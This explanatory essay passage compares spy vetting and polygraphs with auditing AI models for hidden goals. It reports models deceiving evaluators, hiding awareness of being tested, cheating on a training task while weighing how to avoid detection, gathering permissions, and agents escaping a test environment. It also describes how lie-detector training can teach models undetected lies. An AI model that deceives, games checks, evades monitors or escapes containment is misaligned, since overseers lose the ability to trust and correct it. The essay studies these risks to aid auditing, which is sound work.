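An auditor can measure the effect of pressure much better on a model than researchers can on people. Melissa Russano had to compare one group of students with another, because nobody can accuse the same student twice under identical conditions. An auditor can ask a model the same question neutrally, with a threat, with a promise of leniency, or with a false claim to have proof already, each time in a new conversation where the model has no memory of the others. The auditor can also ask about invented misconduct, as investigators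 did with David MacKenzie, and see how often the model admits to it.

However, a thousand fresh conversations with the same model do not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence. If training has taught the model to deny something, it will tend to deny it every time, so the consistency of its answers is little evidence that they are true. A model that doesn't remember its last interview may also know a good deal about interviews. Martin and Mercer warn that its training data may have included every known case of a human insider.

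### Change after approval

Most known spies were already trusted employees when they turned, and Martin and Mercer expect that some models will also turn after they are trusted. New data could change a model's behaviour. Well-meaning staff could gradually rewrite its instructions until it no longer did what its first examiners had approved, or an attacker could secretly add instructions. Graves therefore proposes periodic reinvestigation, and Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to check a model's reliability continuously.

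A developer can prevent one kind of change completely, as no agency could with Ames, by freezing the network's adjustable numbers and confirming that the copy in use is identical to the one the auditors examined. But changing one line of instructions was enough to bring out the Bird Labs organism's goal. An approval should therefore cover a model together with its instructions, its tools and the files it can reach, and should lapse when any of these changes significantly.

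Access tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should. Employees often keep their old permissions when they move to a new job. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model could collect permissions too, for instance by persuading a manager that it needs them for its work.

A mistaken approval also has wider effects for a model than for a person, because every copy of the model has the hidden goal that the auditor missed. A spy missed by a vetting agency is one person, who can be in only one office at a time. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users. The developer could at least correct all the copies at once if somebody found the problem.

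### Complete recordings and false reassurance

A developer could treat a clean result as proof and stop looking for problems, as the National Research Council feared agencies would after a polygraph test. But a developer that stores a model's conversations can correct this mistake later by running them through the same model again and applying a detector that didn't exist at the time. When investigators caught Ames in 1994, they had no way to examine what he had been thinking during his 1986 polygraph test.

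Better instruments may reveal what a model's written answers do not. Graves describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text. Anthropic reported that the method suggested two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they admitted in writing. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translated activations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Graves calls the method a partial translation. A mistranslated activation could mislead an auditor as badly as a misread polygraph chart.

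Recordings help investigators only if they can see them. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had less freedom to examine the main model involved than the FBI had to search Robert Hanssen's rubbish. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

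An outside auditor also has to trust that the records are genuine. Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer who, when asked how a model had responded to one input, sometimes reported its response to a different one. Access to the model's internal layers, especially those nearest the input, was decisive in catching the substitution. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, which are far simpler than a language model, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how easily an auditor could catch it in practice.

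### Training on a detector's verdict

An agency that discovers a disloyal employee can dismiss or prosecute him, but it can't change his loyalties. A developer can retrain a model, using a lie detector to decide which answers to reward. This may make the model honest, or it may teach the model to tell lies that the detector misses. In the second case, the developer still has a dishonest model and has lost a tool that might have exposed it. Loyalty boards encouraged concealment in a similar way.

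Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which outcome developers should expect. They assembled about 65,000 invented conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable material to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples, assuming that experts had identified the lies in them. For the rest, they simulated cheap reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it.

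They gave an undetected lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If a model could not tell which of its lies the detector would catch, its average score for lying would be:

2 × (1 − recall) − 1 × recall = 2 − 3 × recall

With these scores, telling the truth is the better strategy once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But models that learned by trying out their own answers learned to favour the lies it missed, and they lied more than 85 percent of the time even when it caught 60 to 70 percent of lies.

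Training with a lie detector produced mostly honest models when the detector was more sensitive. In one comparison on 100 questions, a model lied in 93 percent of its answers after training with a detector that caught 57 percent of lies, and in 8 percent after training with one that caught 95 percent. The likely reason is that a sensitive detector leaves too few undetected lies in the training data for the model to learn from.

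Two other conditions favoured honesty. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, rather than by trying out their own, lied less than a quarter of the time when the detector caught a realistic share of lies. Penalising a model for drifting too far from its original, more honest version also helped. *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the study, reports that with a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, strengthening this penalty cut the rate of lying from as much as 95 percent to as little as 25 percent. The summary recommends training only with detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies.

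The 2026 follow-up by Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the method worked better on larger models. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies during training, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14 percent is still high. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size and did not test models that reason in writing before they answer.

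The researchers also tried penalising every flagged answer without asking an expert to check it. This was cheaper and made the models about as honest as expert checking did, but it also penalised true statements that the detector had wrongly flagged. In one case, a detector built from different material had a false positive rate of roughly 50 percent. The penalty did not make the models noticeably less honest, but the researchers did not measure its effect on their other abilities.

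All the lies in both studies contradicted facts stated in the conversation, so an expert could identify them by reading it. A developer looking for a hidden goal has no expert who can do this. If the developer doesn't know which denials are false, he can't measure the detector's recall on them, so he can't tell whether training with the detector is more likely to produce an honest model or an evasive one.

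After a developer trains a model on a detector's verdicts, a pass from that detector is weaker evidence of honesty than before, because both honest and evasive models will tend to pass. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. An auditor would have to protect those monitors too, since a developer who repeatedly adjusted a model until it passed them would also be training on their verdicts.
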